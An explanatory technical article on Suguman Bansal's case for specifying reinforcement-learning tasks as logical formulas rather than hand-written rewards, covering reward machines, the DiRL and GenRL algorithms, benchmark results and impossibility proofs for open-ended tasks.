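# Suguman Bansal's case for logical specifications over hand-written rewards in reinforcement learning

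## What Bansal argues, and what a formula can say that a reward cannot

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. A reward function produces these numbers, and in most applications a person writes it by hand. Suguman Bansal works at Georgia Tech on formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with stating exactly what a system should do and proving that it does it. Bansal thinks a hand-written reward is a poor way to specify a long task with many steps. The alternative is to write the task as a logical formula, roughly "eventually reach the loading bay, and always keep clear of the shelves", and train the agent to maximise the probability of making that formula true.

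Bansal made this case by video link on 5 December 2022, in a keynote to the Static Analysis Symposium (SAS), a conference on the automatic analysis of programs. The abstract of the keynote, *Logical Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, begins with the problem that systems produced by reinforcement learning come with no guarantee that they work. Bansal writes that logic and formal reasoning can address some of this, then adds "or can they?" The subtitle, "A Boon or Bane?", also leaves the question open. The accompanying paper, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is a short survey whose only numbered theorem is a negative result. Bansal is the sole author, though a footnote credits parts of the paper to joint work with Rajeev Alur, Osbert Bastani and Kishor Jothimurugan.

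The same four people prepared a tutorial for AAAI, a large AI conference, in February 2023. Bansal's list of talks also includes a keynote at a theoretical computer science conference (FSTTCS) in December 2024, an invited tutorial at the European software conferences ETAPS in May 2025, and another at a European summer school on AI in 2026. In the abstract for a seminar in Singapore in June 2025, Bansal warned that reward design can be "tedious, error-prone" and called formulas more intuitive and precise, but asked again, as in the keynote, whether logic can deliver. Bansal repeated the question in an abstract for the Tata Institute a month later. The most recent full statement is an overview that Bansal wrote with Alur and others for *Communications of the ACM* (CACM) in February 2026, under the same title as the 2022 paper. Others make the same complaint about rewards. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement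 Learning*, the abstract of a talk scheduled for 10 December, Ashutosh Trivedi (2026) warns that a single numerical reward can inadequately describe tasks that involve sequences of events or safety constraints.

### The terms, on an environment with four states

The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its definitions with a small Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment as states, actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. The states are s0, s1, s2 and s3, and the actions are a1 and a2. The agent starts in s0 and should get to s1. From s0, a1 leads to s1 half the time and to s3, a dead end, the other half, while a2 always leads to s2. From s2, either action leads to s1 with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent in s2. Once in s1, the agent stays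 there. The agent knows the states and actions but has to estimate the probabilities by trying actions.

A run is one sequence of states and actions, such as s0, a2, s2, a1, s1 and so on. A policy is the rule that tells the agent which action to take, given the state or the history so far. (Bansal's 2022 paper lets a policy consult the whole history, while the 2025 tutorial lets it consult only the current state. The difference turns out to matter.)

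Now suppose the reward function pays 1 for every step the agent spends in s1 and 0 for every other step. Training maximises the expected total, but each later reward counts for less than the one before, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a run that reaches s1 in one step earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and a run that ends in s3 earns nothing. The policy that chooses a1 therefore has an expected total reward of 4.5.

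A logical specification replaces numerical rewards with a formula that every run either satisfies or does not, in this case "Eventually s1". A policy's score is its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of that policy satisfies the formula. The gamble on a1 scores 0.5. The policy that takes a2 scores 1, because an agent that keeps trying in s2 eventually gets out, however small ε is. The formula therefore clearly favors a2, but the discounted reward may not. With ε = 0.05, the policy that takes a2 has an expected total of only about 2.8. Jothimurugan and colleagues use this gap to illustrate a proof that no discounted reward works for some open-ended tasks.

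### One function doing two jobs

The 2025 tutorial and the CACM overview both argue that rewards are hard to write because reward engineering, the craft of designing reward functions, mixes two problems. Task specification defines what the agent should accomplish, and reward shaping adds intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards it. Someone who writes a reward function by hand is doing both at once, with the same numbers.

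Their example is a warehouse robot that has to carry boxes without hitting anything. The designer must decide when to reward the robot (after each box or after several), how heavily to penalize a collision relative to the reward for a delivery, and how finely to reward partial progress. According to the CACM overview, a robot rewarded only for avoiding obstacles may never move, and one rewarded too much for deliveries may take dangerous shortcuts. Some of the designer's decisions reflect what the warehouse needs and others help the robot learn, but a reader of the finished reward function cannot easily tell which are which. Raising the reward for partial progress to speed up learning may therefore also change the task.

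A specification states the task separately from the reward, for example as "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o", where g means being at the target, o means touching an obstacle, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This formula is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. The reward still needs shaping. The obvious reward to derive from the formula is positive for a run that satisfies it and zero otherwise, which trains agents badly because they so rarely receive anything. Bansal concedes this and notes that most algorithms put intermediate rewards back in. But the formula gives whoever adjusts those rewards, whether a person or a program, a fixed standard to measure the result against. This is a solid benefit even if a reward could also express the task.

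### The same task as code and as a formula

The conference slides for Bansal, Jothimurugan and colleagues' *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) show what a hand-written reward looks like for a modest task. The agent moves about a plane. It must visit region S1 or region S2, then visit S3, and always avoid region O. The reward function on the slide keeps a counter, which starts at 0, and applies these rules at every step:

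| Where the agent is | Counter before | Counter after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| in O | 0 or 1 | unchanged | −10 |
| in S1 or S2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| in S3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| in any other case | 0 or 1 | unchanged | 0 |

The counter is needed because S3 has value only after S1 or S2, and the agent's position does not show whether either has happened.

The formula for the same task is one line:

((eventually S1 or eventually S2) ; eventually S3) ensuring avoid O

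The language is SpectRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani published in 2019, without Bansal. It has four constructions:

- "eventually b" holds if the run reaches a state where b is true. Here b is a yes-or-no test on a single state, such as whether the agent is inside S1.
- "φ ensuring b" holds if the run satisfies φ and b is true in every state along the way.
- "φ₁ ; φ₂" holds if some cut divides the run into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second part that satisfies φ₂.
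- "φ₁ or φ₂" holds if the run satisfies at least one of the two.

An endless run satisfies a SpectRL formula if some initial stretch of it does. So SpectRL cannot express "patrol this corridor for ever", which LTL can.

The code's author had to choose the sizes of the penalty, 10, and the prize, 1. The function subtracts the penalty for each step inside O, so an agent that crosses O slowly loses more than one that crosses it quickly. The counter returns to 0 after each success, so the agent can earn the prize repeatedly by doing laps. The code therefore no longer forbids O, because enough prizes can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the only way out of the starting room passes through O for a single step, and that afterwards the agent can do safe laps that reach S3 every ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the future laps together are worth about 9.5, a little less than the penalty,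 and the best policy is to stay put. With a discount factor of 0.999, they are worth about 99, and the best policy is to cut through O. Under the formula, every run that touches O fails, whatever happens later and whatever the discount factor.

The function also doesn't reset the counter when training starts a new run. Unless the programmer resets it elsewhere, an agent that stopped halfway in one run could earn the reward in the next by going straight to S3.

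The comparison slightly favors the formula. A more careful programmer would end the run as soon as the agent touched O or finished the task, which would avoid most of the problems above. The formula is also shorter partly because it omits the code that decides whether a position is "in O". Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that someone can supply such a test for every state, and the reward function needs the same tests.

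### What Bansal claims for formulas

In a single-author 2022 paper, Bansal claims that logical specifications are expressive, compositional and checkable. They allow "more natural encoding of a large class of desirable properties", Bansal argues, because they combine operators about time with "and", "or" and "not". Bansal adds that a reward function makes sense only for the states and actions it refers to. A formula refers to labels such as "at S1", so it applies to any environment where somebody has attached those labels to the states. By compositionality, Bansal means that small formulas combine into large ones, which a learning algorithm can take apart again. By checkability, Bansal means that a formula gives testers and verification tools something definite to check a trained policy against. Alur, Bansal and colleagues' *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the joint proposal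 for the AAAI tutorial, instead lists faults in rewards: tasks are hard to express in them, they do not compose, and agents "hack" them by collecting the reward without doing what the designer intended.

Bansal and co-authors make a stronger claim about expressiveness in their 2025 tutorial than Bansal made alone. They assert that several tasks "cannot be expressed as rewards" but are easy to write as formulas, and they give one example.

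### Go to t, then return to s

The task is to start at s, go to t, and return to s, which can be written as the formula "Eventually t ; Eventually s". The tutorial argues that no reward function of the form r(state, action) captures this task, because a state between s and t should earn different rewards on the way out and on the way back, and the function's inputs don't include which leg the agent is on.

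That is correct, and a corridor of three cells makes it exact. Call the cells s, m and t, in a row, and let the agent move left or right. When rewards depend only on the current state and action, an agent can always act optimally by taking, in each state, the action with the highest long-run value; Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, recall this textbook fact. A policy of that kind picks one direction in m and sticks to it. If it picks right, the agent may get to t but never gets home. If it picks left, the agent never sees t. Either way the satisfaction probability is 0, and no choice of numbers in the reward function helps. (An agent that tossed a coin in m would complete the round trip sooner or later. But a memoryless reward can make coin-tossing optimal only by making both directions equally good, and then the two hopeless policies are optimal as well.)

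Like the reward, the policy needs memory here, because the right action in m depends on whether the agent has already visited t. Bansal's 2022 definition allows policies to depend on the history, so it suits this task better than the tutorial's definition.

Memoryless rewards have limits well beyond this example. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three general kinds of task and proves that each includes cases with no adequate Markov (memoryless) reward. It also gives efficient procedures that find such a reward when one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three narrower classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks in which risk matters. These results count against memoryless rewards but not in favour of logic. They do bear on whether Bansal and colleagues chose a fair comparison, and the 2021 paper gives that choice some support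 by describing memoryless rewards as the standard in the field.

### Giving the reward a memory

But a reward can depend on what the agent has already done. Toro Icarte and three co-authors introduced the reward machine in 2018, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards accordingly. At each step, the machine receives the events that are true of the agent's situation, changes state if its rules require it, and outputs a reward. In the standard example, a robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot has the coffee, then stays in a second state until the robot reaches the office, and gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the run with no reward.

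A machine for the round trip needs three states, which we can call "outbound", "homebound" and "done":

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| outbound | agent not at t | outbound | 0 |
| outbound | agent at t | homebound | 0 |
| homebound | agent not at s | homebound | 0 |
| homebound | agent at s | done | 1 |

The agent now bases its choices on the pair (cell, machine state). The middle cell is now two states, "m while outbound" and "m while homebound", and the optimal policy goes right in the first and left in the second. The round trip takes four steps and earns 1 at the end. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an environment together with a reward machine is an ordinary MDP whose states are these pairs, so the usual algorithms still apply.

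The counter in the slide code is also a reward machine, written as a global variable that the agent cannot observe. In July 2021, some months before Bansal's group presented those slides at NeurIPS, Sheila McIlraith showed almost the same code, for visiting four places in order, in *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021). She turned this awkward function into a machine with four states, while Bansal's group replaced it with a formula.

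For tasks that finish, those replacements differ much less than the word "cannot" suggests. Finite-trace LTL (LTLf) has the same operators as LTL but applies to runs that end. Any LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which reads a run step by step and ends in an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies the formula. A reward of 1 for ending in an accepting state and 0 otherwise makes the automaton a reward machine.

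The drawback is that the automaton can be very large. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), which Bansal co-wrote, shows that its size can be doubly exponential in the number of operators in the formula. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes the translation steps that produce the two exponentials. The first step turns the formula into an "alternating" automaton of about the same size. The second turns that into a nondeterministic automaton, one that may follow several paths at once, whose states are sets of the earlier states. Since n states have 2ⁿ subsets, this step adds one exponential. The third step makes the automaton deterministic by taking sets again, which adds the other. Ignoring constants, a formula with five operators could in the worst case need 2³² states, or about four billion. The worst case seems to be uncommon. *DeepDFA* (2026) reports that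 the automaton is often quite small in practice, and the one for the round trip has three states.

Formulas can therefore express more than memoryless rewards, but for tasks of this kind their only advantage over reward machines is that they can be easier to write. How much this helps depends on the task and the language. For a plain sequence of places, the machine is a chain with about one state per place, and drawing it is hardly more work than writing the formula. For errands in any order, the formula is much easier to write. McIlraith's machine for bringing both coffee and mail to the office needs four states before the delivery, one each for having neither, only coffee, only mail, and both. Ten errands would need 1,024 states, while in LTL the same requirement is ten short clauses joined by "and". SpectRL loses most of this benefit because it has no "and" between tasks, so its user has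 to spell out the possible orders, of which there are six for three errands. Bansal's 2022 paper and the 2025 tutorial call formulas more natural and more intuitive, but neither tests this on users, so they don't show whether people make fewer mistakes with formulas.

A reward machine can give different rewards for different successes, such as 1 for the coffee and 3 for the mail, whereas a formula only divides runs into successes and failures. Toro Icarte and colleagues consider this an advantage of reward machines. Neither a reward machine nor an LTLf formula can count without limit, since both have only finitely many states. Open-ended tasks are an exception, because some LTL formulas for them have no equivalent discounted reward, even when the reward may depend on the whole history.

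The two approaches overlap in practice. The AAAI tutorial's reading list includes the reward machine paper and another on generating reward machines from LTL, and one of the two algorithms the tutorial teaches is based on them. Toro Icarte and colleagues recommend automatically translating formulas and other languages into reward machines. In that setup, a person writes the formula, a compiler turns it into a reward machine, and the agent trains on the machine's rewards.

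## How splitting a task along its formula helps an agent learn it

A formula sorts finished runs into successes and failures, but a learning algorithm needs numerical rewards. If the task has a deadline of H steps, the simplest conversion is to give a reward of 1 at step H if the run has satisfied the formula, and 0 otherwise. A policy that succeeds in 70% of its runs then has an average reward of 0.7, so the policy with the highest expected reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. Discounting doesn't change which policy is best, because it shrinks the reward for every success by the same factor. In their 2025 tutorial, Bansal, Jothimurugan and others state this as a theorem for all tasks with a fixed deadline.

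Such rewards are rare, and become much rarer as tasks get longer. Suppose an untrained agent, moving at random, completes any one leg of a task about once in a hundred tries. It earns its first reward after about a hundred runs if the task has one leg, but after about a million if it has three in a row. Until then every policy scores 0, so the algorithm cannot rank them.

### Adding intermediate rewards

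Reward shaping gives the agent feedback to learn from sooner. In the tutorial's example, a warehouse robot must get from region A to region B, and the shaped reward at each step is minus its distance from B. A more general method scores how close a state comes to passing each test in the formula. If the test is "within 1 metre of the shelf", the score can be 1 minus the distance in metres. The score is then 0.6 at 40 centimetres and −2 at 3 metres, and it is positive exactly when the test is true. The score for "b₁ and b₂" is the lower of the two scores, and the score for "b₁ or b₂" is the higher. Similar rules extend the scores from single states to whole runs.

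Both methods can change which policy is best. A robot that earns more for being near B may wait on the wrong side of a wall when the way round would first take it further off. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is, and adds this bonus to the reward for a step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is minus the distance to B and γ is 1, a step that brings the robot a metre closer earns 1 and a step a metre back loses 1, so pacing to and fro earns nothing. For any γ, the intermediate terms in the sum of discounted bonuses over H steps cancel, leaving γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_H the last. If the designer sets the potential Φ to 0 at the end of every run, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions don't affect this term, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

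A program can identify the current subgoal from the formula and generate intermediate rewards automatically, so nobody has to design this shaping by hand for each new task. But a person still has to supply a distance for every elementary test, and distances can mislead the agent, as when a straight-line distance ignores walls. In the single-author 2022 paper, Bansal judges that conversions from formulas to rewards mostly work well in environments with finitely many states and for simple tasks in continuous ones.

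### A task that defeats shaping

The formula on the 2021 conference slides, "S1 or S2, then S3, always avoiding O", describes a task in a square of nine connected rooms. The agent starts in the bottom-left room. S1 is in the top-left corner, S2 in the bottom-right and S3 in the top-right. The obstacle O lies on the way to S1. The way to S2 is clear, but walls block the direct route from S2 to S3.

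An agent with a shaped reward tends to learn to reach S2, because that is easier, and then gets stuck. Bansal blames the "inherent greedy nature" of reinforcement learning algorithms. These algorithms improve a policy through small changes, and once the agent reliably reaches S2, a small change towards S1 only makes it collide with O or reach neither S1 nor S2. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that the best policy remains the best but not that the algorithm will find it.

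### DiRL, step by step

Bansal and colleagues designed DiRL to separate the choice of route from the learning of movements. The algorithm first turns the SpectRL formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region of the environment, and each edge is a subtask: get from this region to that one while obeying a safety condition. Each construction in the language has its own rule:

- "Eventually b" produces a start vertex, a vertex for the region where b is true, and an edge between them.
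- "Ensuring b" keeps the graph and adds b to the safety condition on every edge.
- Sequencing joins the end vertices of the first graph to the first subgoals of the second.
- "Or" merges the two start vertices.

The graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators. Bansal and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path through the graph from start to finish.

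For the nine rooms, the graph has four vertices (S0, which is the start, and S1, S2 and S3) and four edges. One edge runs from S2 to S3 because the formula doesn't describe walls. DiRL has to learn by trial that this edge is nearly useless.

To do so, it trains a separate policy for each edge and estimates the probability p that this policy completes its subtask. Each edge has weight −log p. Adding these weights along a route corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the route with the lowest total weight has the highest product of probabilities. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, can then search the graph.

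Suppose that the policies from S0 to S1 and from S1 to S3 succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, and those from S0 to S2 and from S2 to S3 with 0.95 and 0.05. These numbers are only illustrative. With natural logarithms, the search goes as follows:

| Region taken up | Policies trained from it | Cheapest known route to each region still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | to S1 (0.6) and to S2 (0.95) | S1 at 0.51, S2 at 0.05 |
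| S2 | to S3 (0.05) | S1 at 0.51, S3 at 3.05 |
| S1 | to S3 (0.9) | S3 at 0.62 |
| S3 | none, the task is complete | none |

Like the greedy learner, DiRL tries S2 first, but it switches to S1 when S2 turns out badly. The route through S1 succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the route through S2 with probability 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 0.05.

The algorithm trains an edge's policy only when the search needs that edge's cost. In this example the search needs all four costs, so this saves no training. But if the policy from S2 to S3 had succeeded with probability 0.9, the search would have finished at a cost of 0.16 without training the policy from S1 to S3.

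Training in this order also determines where each subtask should begin. A policy trained only from the middle of a room may fail when started from the doorway where the previous policy leaves the agent. DiRL therefore runs the policies it has learned along the best route to a region and starts the next round of training from the states they reach. This requires a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has visited. If that is impossible, Bansal and colleagues suggest replaying the earlier policies from the beginning each time, which uses more samples.

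The finished policy runs the edge policies in order, switching to the next one whenever the agent reaches the next region. It therefore keeps track of which leg the agent is on, which is necessary for a round trip.

The edge policies still learn from shaped rewards. In the experiments, the reward at each step was the score for closeness to the target plus a safety term, which was 0 while the agent was safe and negative otherwise. The penalty for a quick dash through an obstacle may therefore be smaller than the reward gained, just as with a hand-written reward. But DiRL then tests each policy on the real subtask and counts such a dash as a failure. The search therefore uses the policy's true success rate, even though bad shaping can still produce a poor policy.

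### What DiRL does not guarantee

Bansal and colleagues prove that the finished policy satisfies the formula with at least the probability given by its route, 0.54 in the example. The policy can do better because a run may also succeed in some way outside the planned route. They do not prove that the route is the best one, and the 2025 tutorial says that this approach gives up the guarantee of optimality.

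One reason DiRL can miss the best plan is that an edge's chance of success depends on how the agent arrived. Suppose two routes lead to the same room. The first gets there with probability 0.9 but leaves the agent in a corner from which the next subtask succeeds only half the time, a total of 0.45. The second gets there with probability 0.8 and leaves the agent at the next door, where success is certain, a total of 0.8. DiRL trains the next policy only from the first route's arrivals, so it misses the better plan. This cannot happen on an ordinary road map, because a road's length doesn't depend on the road before it. On their poster, Bansal and colleagues accordingly describe the choice of start states as heuristic.

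DiRL also uses a single fixed sequence of regions, though an optimal policy might take the agent through different regions depending on where it is in a room.

### The 2021 experiments

Bansal and colleagues compared DiRL with five other methods. The 2019 SpectRL algorithm compiles a formula into a shaped reward. TLTL scores how close a run comes to satisfying a formula, and learns a policy that has no memory. QRM and HRM learn from reward machines, which the researchers wrote by hand for these tasks and gave continuous rewards. R-AVI plans over regions, and was given the same abstract graph as DiRL.

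In the nine rooms, most methods did reasonably well when the task was to reach either of two corners, or to reach one corner while avoiding the obstacle. When the agent had to choose a corner and then go on to S3, DiRL's competitors failed, except for R-AVI, which succeeded in the version without the obstacle. S1 and S2 are about equally hard to reach in that version, so the failures can't be explained only by methods choosing the easier subgoal. Any method that commits to a corner before learning what lies beyond it can fail. The good results on the simple tasks also suggest that DiRL adds little there. If the graph has only one edge, DiRL amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a shaped reward.

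A larger environment had sixteen rooms. Each segment of a task asked the agent to reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms by way of either remaining corner, while avoiding obstacles. The five tasks ranged from half a segment (two edges in the graph) to four segments (sixteen edges). No competing method succeeded on tasks longer than one segment, while DiRL learned good policies for all of them, even after the experimenters blocked many of the doors. The number of simulated steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. This is still a lot of practice for simple navigation, as the learning curves for the longest task extend to about 17 million steps.

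The third environment was a simulated robot arm that picks up a block, with 25 numbers describing its state. DiRL again learned the tasks and the competitors did not. According to the 2025 tutorial, pick-and-place took fewer than 400,000 samples. The paper plots the success rates for all these experiments but does not list them, so the ranking is easier to read than the exact margins.

The specification for the arm was "be near the block; hold it; lift it; have it at the goal". Only the last of these is the task. The other three are guidance on how to do it, which reward shaping normally provides. The test for "near the block" even requires the gripper to be wide open and slightly above the block. So this formula mixes the task with guidance. Someone who wrote only "eventually have the block at the goal" would get a graph with one edge, and DiRL would then have no advantage. *Automating the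 Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, 2026) describes a tool that adds this kind of detail automatically.

These results support Bansal's claim that formulas are compositional, meaning that an algorithm can split one into parts and learn each part. They are weaker evidence for using formulas over reward machines, because a reward machine also lists the stages of a task, and a planner like DiRL's could in principle search it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that QRM and HRM failed because they do no planning at the upper level. The graph alone was not enough, since R-AVI had it and still failed on the complex tasks. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to R-AVI retraining every edge several times from different start states, whereas DiRL trains each edge at most once.

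Nor does splitting keep every task small. "One of ten places, then one of ten others" needs a hundred edges between the two groups.

### Carrying policies over to shifted tasks

DiRL learns one task at a time. Later work from Bansal's group tries to reuse what an agent has learned when a new task's formula has the same structure but refers to different locations. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2025), which Bansal co-wrote with Subramanian, Kushwah and colleagues, gives the example of a robot arm that moves a tower of blocks to a new spot. Every block requires the same steps, but the arm picks up each one from one block lower than the last and places it one block higher.

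Their algorithm, GenRL, assumes that if the tasks change in a regular way, the policies do too. A policy is a neural network, which is a long list of numbers called weights. In the experiments, GenRL learned two numbers a and b for every weight w, such that the same weight in the next task's policy is

a × w + b

If a weight is 2 in the first policy, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, it is 2.5 in the second and 3 in the third. In the policy for the task ten tasks after the first, the weight is 7, without any training on that task.

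This fails when the best route changes suddenly. If the starting point moves steadily to the right, the agent should at some point switch from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, and a gradual change in the weights can't produce that switch. GenRL therefore applies its rule to each edge of the abstract graph separately and learns a test for which edge to take. In one experiment, it learned to use the first subgoal up to task 4 and the second from then on. The formula's structure therefore has a use besides planning.

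Subramanian and colleagues counted a task as solved if the policy satisfied its formula in more than 90% of 1,000 runs. After training on six tasks in which only the start and the goal moved, GenRL solved up to 99 new ones. It solved 22 tasks with an obstacle and a fixed goal, and 5 that required visiting five places in order. It solved between 5 and 7 tasks with a choice of route, on which none of the other methods generalised meaningfully. In the tower task, GenRL trained on the top four blocks and was tested on the bottom four. It did about as well as the best competitors but used around 10,000 practice steps, while they needed 100,000 to over a million. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when few numbers describe the state and the action.

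GenRL also became unstable as the number of training tasks grew, because it adjusted a single rule using the combined rewards of many half-trained policies. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) presents an algorithm called DIBS, which first trains a separate "teacher" policy for each training task by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then fits the rule so that the policies the rule generates choose the same actions as the teachers.

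Teachers trained independently may solve neighbouring tasks in such different ways that no simple rule can connect their solutions. DIBS therefore penalises each teacher if its weights differ greatly from the previous teacher's. In a test with a simulated drone, the best run solved 26 unseen tasks with this penalty and 3 without it.

Across all the benchmarks, DIBS solved 3.82 times the share of training tasks that GenRL did, and 6.19 times the share of unseen tasks. But the training tasks always included the first and last in the series, so the unseen tasks lay between ones the agent had practised. That is easier than continuing a pattern past its end, as GenRL had to do with the tower. DIBS also depends on every teacher succeeding, and the most complex environment it was tested in needs only five numbers to describe its state.

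### Unseen formulas

A harder test keeps the places and changes the formula. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşık and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods that train one policy on many LTL formulas and then apply it to new ones. None comes from Bansal's group, and neither DiRL nor GenRL is included. The agent moves among letters on a grid, drives a simulated robot among coloured zones, or steers a robot arm to coloured regions. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, first for formulas like those in training and then for unfamiliar ones.

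| Method | What guides the policy | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | an encoding of the rest of the formula | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals from a search over the automaton | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | an encoding of the automaton | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| DeepLTL | an encoding of the sequence of subgoals | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
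| GenZ-LTL | the current subgoal only | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

The unfamiliar formulas are also longer. Successful runs of GenZ-LTL took about twice as many steps on them. A policy that completes a task 84% of the time should complete two such tasks in a row about 71% of the time (0.84² ≈ 0.71). By this rough estimate, length alone could explain most of the decline in DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, but not the decline in LTL2Action, which almost stops working.

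GenZ-LTL is the closest of the five to the idea of learning a task in pieces. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) designed it to split a formula into subgoals of the form "reach this while avoiding that", so a new formula mostly consists of familiar subgoals in a new order. Its results are good evidence for splitting, but the same team built both the method and the benchmark. GenZ-LTL is also the only one of the five that treats safety conditions as hard constraints, so splitting may not fully explain its results. GCRL-LTL works through subgoals too, but it does no better than RAD-embeddings on unfamiliar formulas in two of the three environments.

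Safety was a particular weakness on open-ended tasks, such as repeatedly visiting several letters while avoiding others. On these, GCRL-LTL broke the safety condition in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. GenZ-LTL's success rate also fell as Guo and colleagues lengthened the sequences and added regions to avoid. They list adapting to elementary tests absent from training as an open problem. GenRL handles a limited version of this problem, in which the places shift by a regular rule but the formula's structure stays the same.

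## What no learning algorithm can guarantee for open-ended tasks

"Always keep clear of the shelves" and "eventually reach the loading bay" have no deadline. When a formula has a fixed deadline, a single reward at the end ensures that the best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the formula. Without a deadline, this can fail. In their 2025 tutorial, Bansal and three co-authors report that some open-ended formulas have no equivalent discounted reward, and that no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for them after a number of samples fixed in advance. Bansal's 2022 survey contains only the second result.

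### Why discounting favours the gamble

In the tutorial's four-state example, the agent can gamble on a1, which reaches s1 half the time, or take a2 and wait in s2 for an exit of probability ε. With a reward of 1 for every step in s1, the expected totals are:

- a1: γ / (2(1 − γ))
- a2: εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, a1 has an expected return of 49.5 and a2 about 8.9, but a1 still satisfies "eventually s1" with probability 0.5 and a2 with probability 1. An agent that takes a2 waits an average of 1,000 steps in s2, and by then a reward of 1 is discounted to about 0.00004.

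Comparing the two expressions shows that a2 earns more only if ε is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 here. Raising γ to 0.9999 lowers this threshold to about 0.0001, and a2 then earns roughly 9,090, compared with 5,000 for the alternative. But if ε were 0.00005, a2 would earn less even with this higher γ, and the designer has to choose γ without knowing ε.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a cleverer reward function doesn't help. In a version of the environment where a1 always reaches s1 and s2 has no exit, any reward and discount factor proposed for "eventually s1" must give a higher total to the run that reaches s1 than to the run stuck in s2. Suppose the probabilities then change slightly, so that a1 very occasionally fails and s2 has an exit that the agent takes thousands of years to find.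 Neither total changes much, because discounting leaves almost no weight on anything that happens so late. The reward therefore still favours a1, although only a2 now satisfies the formula with certainty.

This argument applies however the reward is calculated, so it also covers reward machines and any other reward that depends on the history. It does assume that the environment is unknown. Alur and colleagues cite a construction by Bozkurt and others that works for any LTL formula if the discount factor is high enough, but how high it must be depends on the transition probabilities. For a similar method with a different parameter, they report that people usually pick a large default value.

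### What a PAC guarantee promises

An algorithm might be able to learn from the formula without converting it to a discounted reward. The usual standard for such an algorithm is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance and an acceptable probability of failure, say 0.1 for each. The algorithm uses these values and the numbers of states and actions to compute a sample size N. After N samples, it must produce, with probability at least 0.9, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within 0.1 of the best possible.

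The guarantee must hold in every environment of that size, so N can't depend on the transition probabilities. The guarantee is useful because the user knows when to stop training without knowing the environment. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

(The definition in Bansal's 2022 survey instead limits how many inadequate policies the algorithm may output over an unlimited run. The impossibility result holds either way.)

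### Two environments that look the same

The clearest proof comes from Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, who worked independently of Bansal's group. The agent starts in state g and should eventually reach h. State q is a dead end. The two environments differ only in which action leads where:

| | Action a1 in g | Action a2 in g |
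|---|---|---|
| First environment | to h with probability p, otherwise stay | to q with probability p, otherwise stay |
| Second environment | to q with probability p, otherwise stay | to h with probability p, otherwise stay |

Always taking a1 succeeds with probability 1 in the first environment, and always taking a2 does so in the second, however small p is.

Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ and the algorithm takes a million samples. The probability that none of them shows the agent leaving g is (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000, or about 0.99. In that case, the samples are equally likely in both environments.

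Suppose first that the algorithm must output a policy that always takes the same action in g. If it responds to those records by choosing a1, its policy is perfect in the first environment and useless in the second. If it chooses a2, the reverse is true. Either way, the algorithm fails about 99% of the time in one of the two environments.

A randomised policy that tosses a coin at every step avoids total failure, succeeding with probability 0.5 in both environments. The agent leaves g with the same probability p whichever action it takes, and the action it takes on the step when it leaves determines where it ends up. An action that leads to h in one environment leads to q in the other, so the two satisfaction probabilities of any policy add up to 1, even if the policy uses memory and randomness. The best possible satisfaction probability is 1 in each environment, so no policy can be within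 0.1 of the best in both.

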